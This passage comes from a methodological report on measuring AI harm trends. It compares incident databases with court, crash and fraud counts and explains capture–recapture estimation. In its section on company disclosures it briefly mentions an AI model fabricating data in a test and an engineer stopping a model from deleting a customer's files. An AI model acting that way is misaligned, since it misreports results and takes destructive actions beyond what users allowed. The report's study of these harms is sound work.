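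The recorded share falls if the database gets worse or the outside count gets better. The outside count's rules therefore need to stay much the same, or at least change on known dates.

Reports of AI-generated child abuse imagery fail this test. Companies send them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that the numbers depend on how much each company invests in detection. Anthropic reported no material in 2023. If companies install better filters, o rises, and AIID will seem to miss more of this harm even if its coverage has not changed.

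Mengesha and colleagues found six AIID entries on wrongful arrests after a facial recognition match for 2022 and six for 2024, while the American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases in each year. The ratio is the same in both years, but an outside list that is shorter than the database can't be used to measure how much the database misses.

### Court filings with invented citations

Court decisions provide a better test. *AI Hallucination Cases*, compiled by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged, a choice Charlotin describes as a judgment call.

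Charlotin's list has grown fast. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025, about 90% from that year. The list had 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, 2,184 by 10 October. The roughly 640 decisions from 2025 already outnumber the 362 incidents of every kind that the AI Index found in AIID for the same year.

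Vaquill also counted the American cases that involved a lawyer: 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has at least five of the 2025 cases. Its *Judicial integrity* listing includes filings by lawyers for the founder of MyPillow, for families suing Walmart, for a party suing State Farm, for Alabama's prisons and for Anthropic. Five is a minimum because AIID has no single label for these cases and some appear under other headings.

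Even without an exact number, we can work out how many cases from 2025 AIID would need to match its share from earlier years. If it recorded just one of the 14 American lawyers' cases from 2024, or 7%, it would need 15 from 2025. A database that held only *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made invented citations famous, would have one of the four known cases from 2023, or 25%. To match that share, AIID would need 52 cases from 2025, or about one in seven of all its incidents for the year. That seems very unlikely, so the recorded share of this harm has probably fallen since 2023.

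The size of the fall is uncertain. The list was already attracting press coverage in May 2025, and decisions from before then may be harder to find than later ones. If there were really 28 cases in 2024, one AIID entry would be only 3.6% of them, and AIID would need seven or eight entries for 2025 to match that share.

A second calculation puts AIID's recent additions of citation cases at no more than about 4% of Charlotin's. Charlotin's list grew by about five decisions a day between mid-May and October 2026, which implies roughly 460 over three months. From May to July, AIID added 19 dated incidents in its whole group of errors in legal and other formal records, and some of those had nothing to do with citations.

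The missing cases differ systematically from the recorded ones. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, found that 114 cases involving lawyers came overwhelmingly from solo practitioners or small firms. AIID's entries mention much better-known firms, including K&L Gates, Latham & Watkins, Morgan & Morgan and Boies Schiller, the last in an entry about a suit against the Church of Scientology. People who represent themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American cases on Charlotin's list, but none of AIID's five cases from 2025 mentioned above. This is what one would expect if invented citations no longer made the news unless somebody prominent was involved.

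Other outside counts of the same harm give somewhat different totals. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared Charlotin's American cases in early June with those that the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had marked with a warning:

| | Federal | State | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

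The three nearly agree about federal courts, but Westlaw marked fewer than half as many state cases as Charlotin found. Their rules also change. Westlaw reworded its warning in spring 2026, and the law librarian who compiled these figures noticed only because an automatic search for the old wording stopped finding new cases. A chart of that search's results would have shown new cases dropping to zero because of the new wording.

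None of the three can include invented citations that nobody caught. Courts and opposing lawyers may now be checking more carefully, so part of the rise from 14 to 207 may come from better detection. If so, o in the formula above would have risen, and AIID's share of all invented citations would have fallen by less than its share of those that courts wrote about. AIID would still have missed a growing share of known, public cases.

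### Driverless-car crashes

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems under certain conditions, such as when someone needs hospital treatment, an airbag deploys or a vehicle hits a pedestrian. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. About 68% of NHTSA's reports concern Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. If that proportion held in both years, Waymo accounted for around 365 reports in 2024 and 694 in 2025.

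Most events in the AI Incident Database's *Waymo* listing are not crashes. They include robotaxis honking at one another through the night, a person trapped in a car's trunk and a traffic jam during a power cut. Two collisions, one with a cyclist and one with a delivery robot, appear to date from 2024. Two more, one that killed a well-known neighbourhood cat and one that hurt a cyclist in a bike lane, appear to date from 2025. The database's editors did not add the bike-lane collision until 2026.

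That gives 5.5 entries per thousand crash reports in 2024 and 2.9 in 2025, a drop of nearly half. The drop means very little because it is based on only four collisions. If AIID had recorded the same share of crashes in both years, chance alone would put at least two of the four in 2024 about 43% of the time. The comparison does show that AIID records well under 1% of reportable Waymo crashes, even though driverless cars are among the most heavily covered uses of AI.

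NHTSA's count of crash reports also has flaws. Two companies may report the same crash, and the agency sometimes receives a second report when new information appears. In June 2025 it also introduced a $1,000 threshold for crashes that only damage property, so figures for the second half of that year may leave out minor crashes that earlier figures included. Without this change, crash reports would have risen more steeply and AIID's apparent share would have been even lower.

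### Investment scams

The recorded share of deepfake investment scams appears to have been steadier. Mengesha and colleagues found 13 matching AIID entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025, a 1.6-fold increase. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI grew 1.5-fold, from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025.

| Harm | AIID entries, 2024 and 2025 | Outside count, 2024 and 2025 | Entries per 1,000, 2024 and 2025 |
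|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations, US lawyers | unknown; at least 5 | 14; 207 | unknown; at least 24 |
| Waymo collisions | 2; 2 | about 365; about 694 | 5.5; 2.9 |
| Deepfake investment scams | 13; 21 | 48,000; 73,000 | 0.27; 0.29 |

The complaints cover all investment fraud, with or without AI. In 2025, the first year the FBI reported how many mentioned AI, about 4,400 did, or 6%. If only 3% had involved AI in 2024, complaints about AI scams would have tripled, from about 1,400 to 4,400, and AIID's share of them would have fallen by nearly half, from 0.9% to 0.5%. If the proportion had been 6% in both years, AIID's share would have been steady. Since AI tools for faking voices and faces were getting better and cheaper, it seems more likely that the proportion rose.

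Many victims don't mention AI because they never learn that a celebrity in a video was fake, and most never complain. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggested that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. The FBI's total therefore greatly undercounts victims, though this would not distort the trend if the same fraction complained each year.

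### How fast has use grown?

Another way to estimate whether the recorded share has risen or fallen is to start with how much AI is used. This covers AIID as a whole instead of one harm at a time, but it requires a strong assumption about safety.

By the AI Index's figures, AIID's incident count was 1.55 times as high in 2025 as in 2024. For chatbots and self-harm, harm per conversation fell to about 0.57 of its earlier level. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that driverless cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so their reported crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4, or to 0.58 of the earlier rate. Suppose that AI in general improved by about as much.

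The usage index in the insurance study grew about 4.4-fold a year. If harm per use fell each year to 0.57 times its level the year before, total harm would have grown 2.5-fold a year. AIID's count grew only 1.55-fold a year, so the share of harms it recorded would have fallen by 38% a year.

The number of people using AI grew more slowly than that index. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025. Averaging the figures for the start and end of each year gives 220 million for 2024 and 575 million for 2025, a 2.6-fold increase. Harm would then have grown 1.5-fold, and AIID's share would have stayed about the same.

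The answer therefore depends on the definition of use. The broader index rises when a programmer leaves AI agents running overnight or a model spends longer reasoning about each answer, and neither is likely to produce many more scam victims or wrongful arrests. The number of users doesn't reflect the heavier use by people who have come to rely on chatbots for hours a day. AIID also covers older technologies, such as facial recognition, whose use has probably grown more slowly than either measure, so the larger fall is probably an overestimate for the database as a whole. But two improving technologies are weak evidence about all the others, and harm from deliberate misuse may well have become more common per use.

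### New reporting laws

Mengesha and colleagues describe three laws that require companies to report incidents. Such laws could raise the recorded share of harms, but so far they cover few incidents, and even fewer are made public.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be reported to national authorities. It was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for many high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has to combine or publish these reports. The definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

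California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, applies to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. It covers catastrophic harms, certain security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Under the European and Californian rules, as Booth also points out, only the most serious or safety-critical incidents reach the threshold, so a voice-cloning scam or an invented court citation would not.

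These laws will therefore provide little data on most of the harms in AIID. Mengesha and colleagues don't expect current or forthcoming rules to add much to the public data. A small exception is SB 53, which requires California's emergency services office to publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year from 2027. These summaries could provide a count of the rarest and most serious incidents that is independent of AIID and follows rules set by law. They couldn't show a trend before the second summary in 2028.

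If the reports did become public, the databases' counts from before and after the change would not be comparable. Suppose ten frontier-model incidents happen every year and the press finds two. In the first year of full disclosure, the count would rise from two to ten, and a chart without a note about the law would make it look as if incidents had suddenly become five times as common.

### Companies that publish their own failures

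Voluntary disclosure is changing faster than the law. Until recently, outsiders seldom heard about failures that companies found during testing. The six cases that OpenAI released in September 2026 are one sign that this is changing. Booth reported an earlier example from November 2025, when Anthropic revealed that it had intercepted a large cyberattack carried out with its Claude Code assistant. Victims and reporters could not easily have discovered the six cases or the cyberattack on their own.

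AIID was adding about 60 incidents a month in the autumn of 2026. Six reports from one company would make up a tenth of a month's additions if the editors gave each its own incident number. If five companies each published six such reports a month, the monthly total would rise by half without any change in how models behave.

Whether AIID counts such cases depends on how its editors apply their rule on near harm. A model that fabricates data in a closed test may not qualify. The argument for inclusion is stronger when an engineer stops a model from deleting a customer's files. AIID already includes some safety tests, which come from people looking for bad answers rather than people harmed by them. Such tests made up three of its 12 self-harm entries for 2025 and none for 2024.

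Company statistics can also jump for reasons unrelated to harm. In 2024, OpenAI withdrew a feature that let people make shared ChatGPT conversations discoverable and removed the existing links in bulk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that those removals accounted for more than 80% of the moderation measures OpenAI took on its own initiative that year, and excludes them from its analysis. Including them would have made harm appear to spike in 2024 and fall sharply in 2025.

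Voluntary disclosure of failed tests raises the recorded share of harms mainly for the few companies that choose it. A company that publishes every failed test will appear in the databases more often than one that publishes nothing, and its record will seem to worsen from the month it starts. Analysts can reduce this distortion by counting incidents found in testing separately from those that reached the public, and by noting when each company began to publish.

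## Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

Few kinds of AI harm have an outside count, but AIID, AIM and AIAAIC are three separate lists of roughly the same thing, and two incomplete lists can sometimes be enough to estimate what both have missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. *Two Wrongs Make a Right* (Cook, Blas and colleagues, 2016) explains it with fish in a pond. Somebody nets some fish, marks them, releases them and nets a second catch. The share of the second catch that is marked indicates how much of the pond's population the first catch included, so if few fish are marked, most of the fish in the pond are still uncaught.

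Suppose list A has 300 incidents, list B has 500, and 100 appear on both. List B therefore contains a third of the incidents on list A. If it also contains a third of all incidents, its 500 entries imply a total of 1,500:

N = (300 × 500) / 100 = 1,500

The two lists together name 700 different incidents, so an estimated 800 are on neither.

### Four assumptions

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an incident no more or less likely to be on the other. It also assumes that every incident has the same chance of getting onto a given list, that the analyst matches entries correctly, and that both lists define an incident the same way. The table shows how breaking three of these assumptions would affect the example.

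| What happens | Overlap counted | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 100 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Shared news sources double the overlap | 100 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| The analyst misses 20 real matches | 80 | 1,875 | 1,500 |
| The analyst adds 25 false matches | 125 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| 200 entries on list B fall outside list A's definition | 100 | 1,500 | 900 (by A's definition) |

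AI incident databases violate all of these assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues think that AIID and AIM probably draw on many of the same sources, and Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC has submitted incidents directly to AIID. A story in a major newspaper is likely to reach all three databases, so they overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate is too low.

Lists can also overlap less than chance would produce. HRDAG (2015), a group of statisticians who study deaths in conflicts, points out that this can happen when the compilers of two lists concentrate on different regions or periods, and that the estimate is then too high. Atherton's searches of the Kosovan press may have had this effect, because AIM relies on large international outlets. Nobody can tell from the lists alone which effect is larger.

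The estimate is usually too low as well when some incidents are more likely to be recorded than others. Suppose there are 200 prominent incidents, of which each database independently records 80%, and 2,000 obscure ones, of which each records 5%. Each database then has 260 entries, and they share 133. The formula gives 508 incidents when there are 2,200. Estimating each group separately would give the right total, but an analyst would have to know which features make an incident obscure.

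Matching entries across databases is difficult because AIID and AIAAIC share only six fields, and AIM can split one event into several entries. The databases also define incidents differently, so an event outside one database's definition looks like one it missed.

### What the method can't see

Harms that never reach the news cannot appear on any of these lists. If reporters cover 1,000 harms and miss another 9,000, even a perfect calculation would give 1,000, because it estimates only the incidents that the news covered and the databases could have found.

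That smaller number could still be useful. If AIID's count rose by half while the estimated number of incidents in the news stayed the same, the rise would have come from better collection.

Even this comparison gets the trend right only if the dependence between the lists stays steady. Let d be the actual overlap divided by the overlap that independent lists would have. The estimate is then roughly N/d, where N is the true number of incidents. If AIID's editors started using AIM to find leads, d would rise and the estimate would fall, even if N stayed the same. Capture–recapture therefore assumes steady dependence between lists instead of a steady recorded share. That assumption may be safer, but someone would have to check it.

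### What researchers found in conflict data

Political scientists who count protests, riots and killings also depend on the news, and for years they have tested how much it misses. In *No News Is Good News*, Hendrix and Salehyan (2015) treated Associated Press and Agence France-Presse reports as two lists of conflict events in Africa. They estimated that the two agencies captured about 76% of all events and missed far fewer of the significant ones. Both agencies were more likely to report an event if it was deadly or large, or if it involved government repression.

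The true share may be lower than 76%, because both agencies could easily miss events in the same remote village. If their overlap was 1.5 times that expected by chance, the true total was 1.5 times the estimate and the agencies captured about 51% of events.

Cook and colleagues later developed a method that lets each source's chance of missing an event depend on features of the event, such as its distance from a reporter's office. This helps with unequal chances, but the method still assumes that the sources are independent once it accounts for those features. They also showed that merging two lists is not enough. In a simulation where one source missed about 35% of events and the other about 20%, a standard analysis of the merged list produced confidence intervals that never contained the true effect of the factor under study.

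Researchers could run a harder test during the war in Iraq by comparing news reports with records that reporters hadn't written. The Iraq Body Count project has tallied violent deaths since the 2003 invasion, mainly from the media. For *Media Coverage of Violent Deaths in Iraq* (2008), 18 master's students each interviewed someone in Iraq, nearly always in Baghdad, about the ten violent deaths closest to the interviewee's home. The Baghdad residents described 161 deaths. The students believed that 39 of these (24%) were in Iraq Body Count and that another 13 might be, so they estimated that the press had missed between 68% and 76% of the 161 deaths.

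The sample was small and far from random. The students were certain in only 61 cases that a death was absent, so even the lower estimate includes 48 others about which they were apparently less sure. But the interviews could reveal deaths that no journalist had covered, which a comparison of two newspapers can't do.

In 2010 WikiLeaks released the US military's incident logs. Iraq Body Count's *Iraq War Logs* (2010) estimated that they contained 15,000 previously unknown civilian deaths, most from incidents that killed one to three people. Two teams then checked how many of the logged events were already in Iraq Body Count's database. Carpenter and colleagues drew a systematic random sample of 2,500 fatal records for *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count* (2013), and Iraq Body Count checked a sample of its own. Both teams found about 95% of the largest events in the database, but for incidents with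 one victim, Carpenter's team found 17% and Iraq Body Count found 74%.

That disagreement would greatly change a capture–recapture estimate. If Iraq Body Count held 1,000 single-victim incidents, a match rate of 17% would imply about 5,900 in total, while a match rate of 74% would imply about 1,350.

In *Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count*, Ball and Price trace much of the difference to composite records. One Iraq Body Count entry describes 35 bodies found across Baghdad on 1 November 2006. The military logs also list 35 bodies for that day, spread over 27 records. Iraq Body Count treated them as the same deaths, but the original entry has too little detail to show whether all of them match or only some. Ball and Price suspect that Iraq Body Count matched too freely and that Carpenter's team, which used a less detailed version of the logs, missed some real matches.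 Iraq Body Count's team disagrees with their conclusions.

AI incident databases also have composite entries, such as AIM's general stories about chatbots and self-harm. Ball and Price's organisation, HRDAG, uses only records with a victim's name, a date and a place, but a record of a voice-cloning scam may not name the victim.

Ball and Price also counted the sources that reported each event. Single-victim incidents had an average of 2.8 sources, and those with at least 15 victims had 12.5. More than a quarter of the single-victim incidents had only one source, which suggests that many others had none. For Iraq, Ball and Price caution against estimating the missing incidents from the number with one report, two reports and so on, because journalists follow one another's stories, which again makes the estimate too low. AIID attaches news reports to each incident, so an analyst could try the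 same method there, but it would have a further problem because contributors sometimes stop looking for articles once they have enough.

Household surveys can also reach people whom reporters missed. *The Violent Death Toll from the Iraq War* (Spagat, 2024) compares Iraq Body Count with six sample surveys, month by month where the data allow. A survey about AI scams could be compared with an incident database in a similar way, though many victims would not know that AI was involved.

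### A test with a known total

Nobody knows the true total in Iraq, so we can't tell which estimate was right. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on computer records, where a complete count was available. In each run, software replayed 316 to 353 actions while two activity logs recorded them. Partway through, Theodoro shut down the equipment carrying both logs, so the logs lost many of the same actions.

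With those two logs alone, the 95% confidence interval contained the true total in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate averaged 54 actions too low. Theodoro then added a different kind of record, the state of the system's data at the end of the run. That record missed anything a later action had overwritten, but it didn't depend on the equipment that failed. With it, the interval contained the true total in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults. If all of those count as failures, the interval contained the true total in 90% of the 300 runs.

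Simulated losses showed two other weaknesses. In one setting, matching records by what the action did instead of by an exact identifier cut the success rate from 95% to 40%. In another, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the end-of-run record couldn't show. The success rate fell to 19% but the intervals barely widened, so an analyst who saw only the results would have had no warning that they were wrong.

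AIID and AIM are more like the two activity logs, since an incident that newspapers ignore is missing from both. It would be better to compare AIID with a list that doesn't come from the news, such as court filings, insurance claims or complaints to a regulator. Even those lists aren't fully independent of news coverage, because lawsuits attract reporters.

### Measuring the overlap between AI databases

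None of the studies cited above that compare AIID, AIM or AIAAIC reports how many incidents the databases share. Mengesha and colleagues come closest, with counts of individual cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2025. They found six in AIID and three in AIM but don't report how many appear in both. If all three AIM cases were also in AIID, capture–recapture would give an estimated total of six. The estimate would be nine if the databases shared two cases and 18 if they shared one. If they shared none, the formula would divide by zero. Narrow topics have too few cases for the method, so an analyst would have to combine related topics.

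The simplest way to measure the overlap would be to draw a random sample of AIID incidents from each year and look for each one in AIM and AIAAIC. The sample should include only events that fit all the databases' definitions, dated by when they happened, and the analyst should wait long enough for late entries to be added. Two people could search for names, places and article links, and label each incident as found, possibly found or not found. Reporting the overlap with and without the possible matches would show how much it depends on judgement. In the Iraq studies, this dependence was discovered only when two teams disagreed.

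With 200 incidents a year and about 40% of them found in AIM, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. The analyst could detect a change between two years only if it were at least ten points. Separate estimates for each type of harm would require more incidents, perhaps 200 of each type. AIM makes the work slower because users can download only 100 results at a time, while AIID publishes its whole database.

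The analyst should also run the search in the other direction, looking in AIID for AIM's incidents. If AIID contained 40% of AIM's incidents for 2024 but only 30% for 2025, its coverage of incidents in the news probably fell. The analyst should also record how often both databases cite the same article and how often AIAAIC submitted the AIID entry. If those proportions rose, the databases became more dependent on each other, and a larger overlap would be weaker evidence of good coverage.

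### A framework that can refuse to answer

Mengesha and colleagues' approach depends much less on the database count. An analyst starts with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. For example, the analyst might ask how many crashes with injury or damage driverless cars have per million miles on American public roads in a calendar year. Asking "Are driverless cars getting more dangerous?" leaves all of those choices open.

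The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure separately for two periods. Each estimate belongs to one of four tiers:

1. An authoritative source measures the quantity directly, as the US road-safety agency does with crash reports.
2. Several partial sources together give an estimate, as in the study of chatbots and self-harm.
3. No usable figures exist, so experts suggest a plausible range.
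4. The experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, and the analyst declines to give an estimate.

The framework classifies trends using estimates of exposure and harm per use. A trend is "escalating" if both are rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising while harm per use falls, "concentrating" if exposure is falling while harm per use rises, and "receding" if both are falling. A trend can also be "unclassifiable". Confidence in the result is the same as confidence in the weaker estimate.

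Driverless-car crashes were classified as mitigating, with a weight of 91%. Three other questions were unclassifiable, including one about data breaches at large financial firms after attacks that used AI. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, such breaches fell from 117 to 50, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations send Verizon their data, but a simple chart would have shown it as an improvement of more than half.

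They also declined to classify wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches. The documented cases numbered in single digits each year, and seven federal agencies had together run about 60,000 searches by April 2023. State and local police run most searches, but nobody systematically counts theirs. The true number of wrongful arrests could therefore lie almost anywhere in a wide range.

Analysts also have to state how uncertain each estimate is. For example, a factor of two means the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer then draws thousands of sets of possible values and checks which category each set falls into. If the draws disagree about the direction of a trend, the framework moves some of the probability to "unclassifiable". The 59% it gives to "mitigating" for chatbots and self-harm includes this adjustment. With the same inputs, about 82% of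 the draws fell into that category before the adjustment.

The researchers chose these factors by rough judgement. They used a factor of two for harm in the chatbot study, but with a factor of three, the weight on "mitigating" would drop to about 39% and "unclassifiable" would become the most likely answer at 49%.

The framework uses incident databases mainly to set a minimum, because the true number of harms can't be lower than the number recorded. At present that minimum has almost no effect, since twelve AIID entries do little to constrain an estimate of 4 million conversations. The framework therefore mostly avoids the problem of a changing recorded share, but only where better sources exist. It also compares just two periods, so it would miss a sudden rise and fall within one of them.

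The researchers' software for searching the databases follows a stricter rule and reports no trend if either period has fewer than three matching incidents. AIID had only two for chatbots and self-harm in 2024, so its rise to 12 shouldn't count as a trend under that rule, although the researchers mention it as consistent with their main estimate.

### Cheaper safeguards

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that an analyst needs one to two hours to answer one question with their framework. Databases could make their ordinary counts more reliable with less ambitious changes.

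Editors could choose a fixed panel of sources, say 50 news outlets in several languages, and search them every year with the same terms, rules and amount of time. They would still add incidents from elsewhere, but would publish the panel's count separately. AIM could do the same by continuing to run its old software on a fixed set of outlets after it adopts a new version. If the full database grew by 80% and the panel's count by 25%, much of the difference would probably come from wider searching.

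A panel needs to be fairly large. If it found 80 incidents one year and 100 the next, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 7% fall to a 68% rise because of chance alone. A panel also can't correct for newsrooms losing interest in AI failures, and some of its outlets will eventually close or change what they cover.

Counting only severe events partly addresses that weakness. In Africa and Iraq, the press rarely missed the largest events. If a database already records 95% of some kind of event, better coverage can raise the count by only about 5%. The criterion for severity should be a fact, such as whether someone died, because the two reviewers in the MIT test often disagreed about how severe an event was.

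However, deaths involving AI may be harder to count than war deaths. A bombing is part of a war, but a family may never learn that a relative who died by suicide had been talking to a chatbot. Deaths are also rare in the databases, so a few cases can change the trend. We can also learn little from them about other harms, such as scams or biased credit scores.

The easiest safeguard is to publish a reversal threshold next to each trend, which is the change in the share of incidents recorded that would account for the whole trend. AIID's count of deepfake investment scams rose from 13 to 21, so the threshold is a 62% rise in that share. A rise that large could easily happen when the share is tiny and editors are searching new countries.

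Reported driverless car crashes per million miles fell by 42% between 2024 and 2025. Companies reported 1,021 crashes for 2025, and about 740 more would have to be missing for the true rate to have stayed the same. The new $1,000 damage threshold for reporting probably excluded some, but 740 seems too many for a rule that applied for about half the year and affected only minor crashes. For wrongful arrests, however, even a small drop in the share that AIID recorded would hide an increase, because its count was the same for 2022 and 2024.
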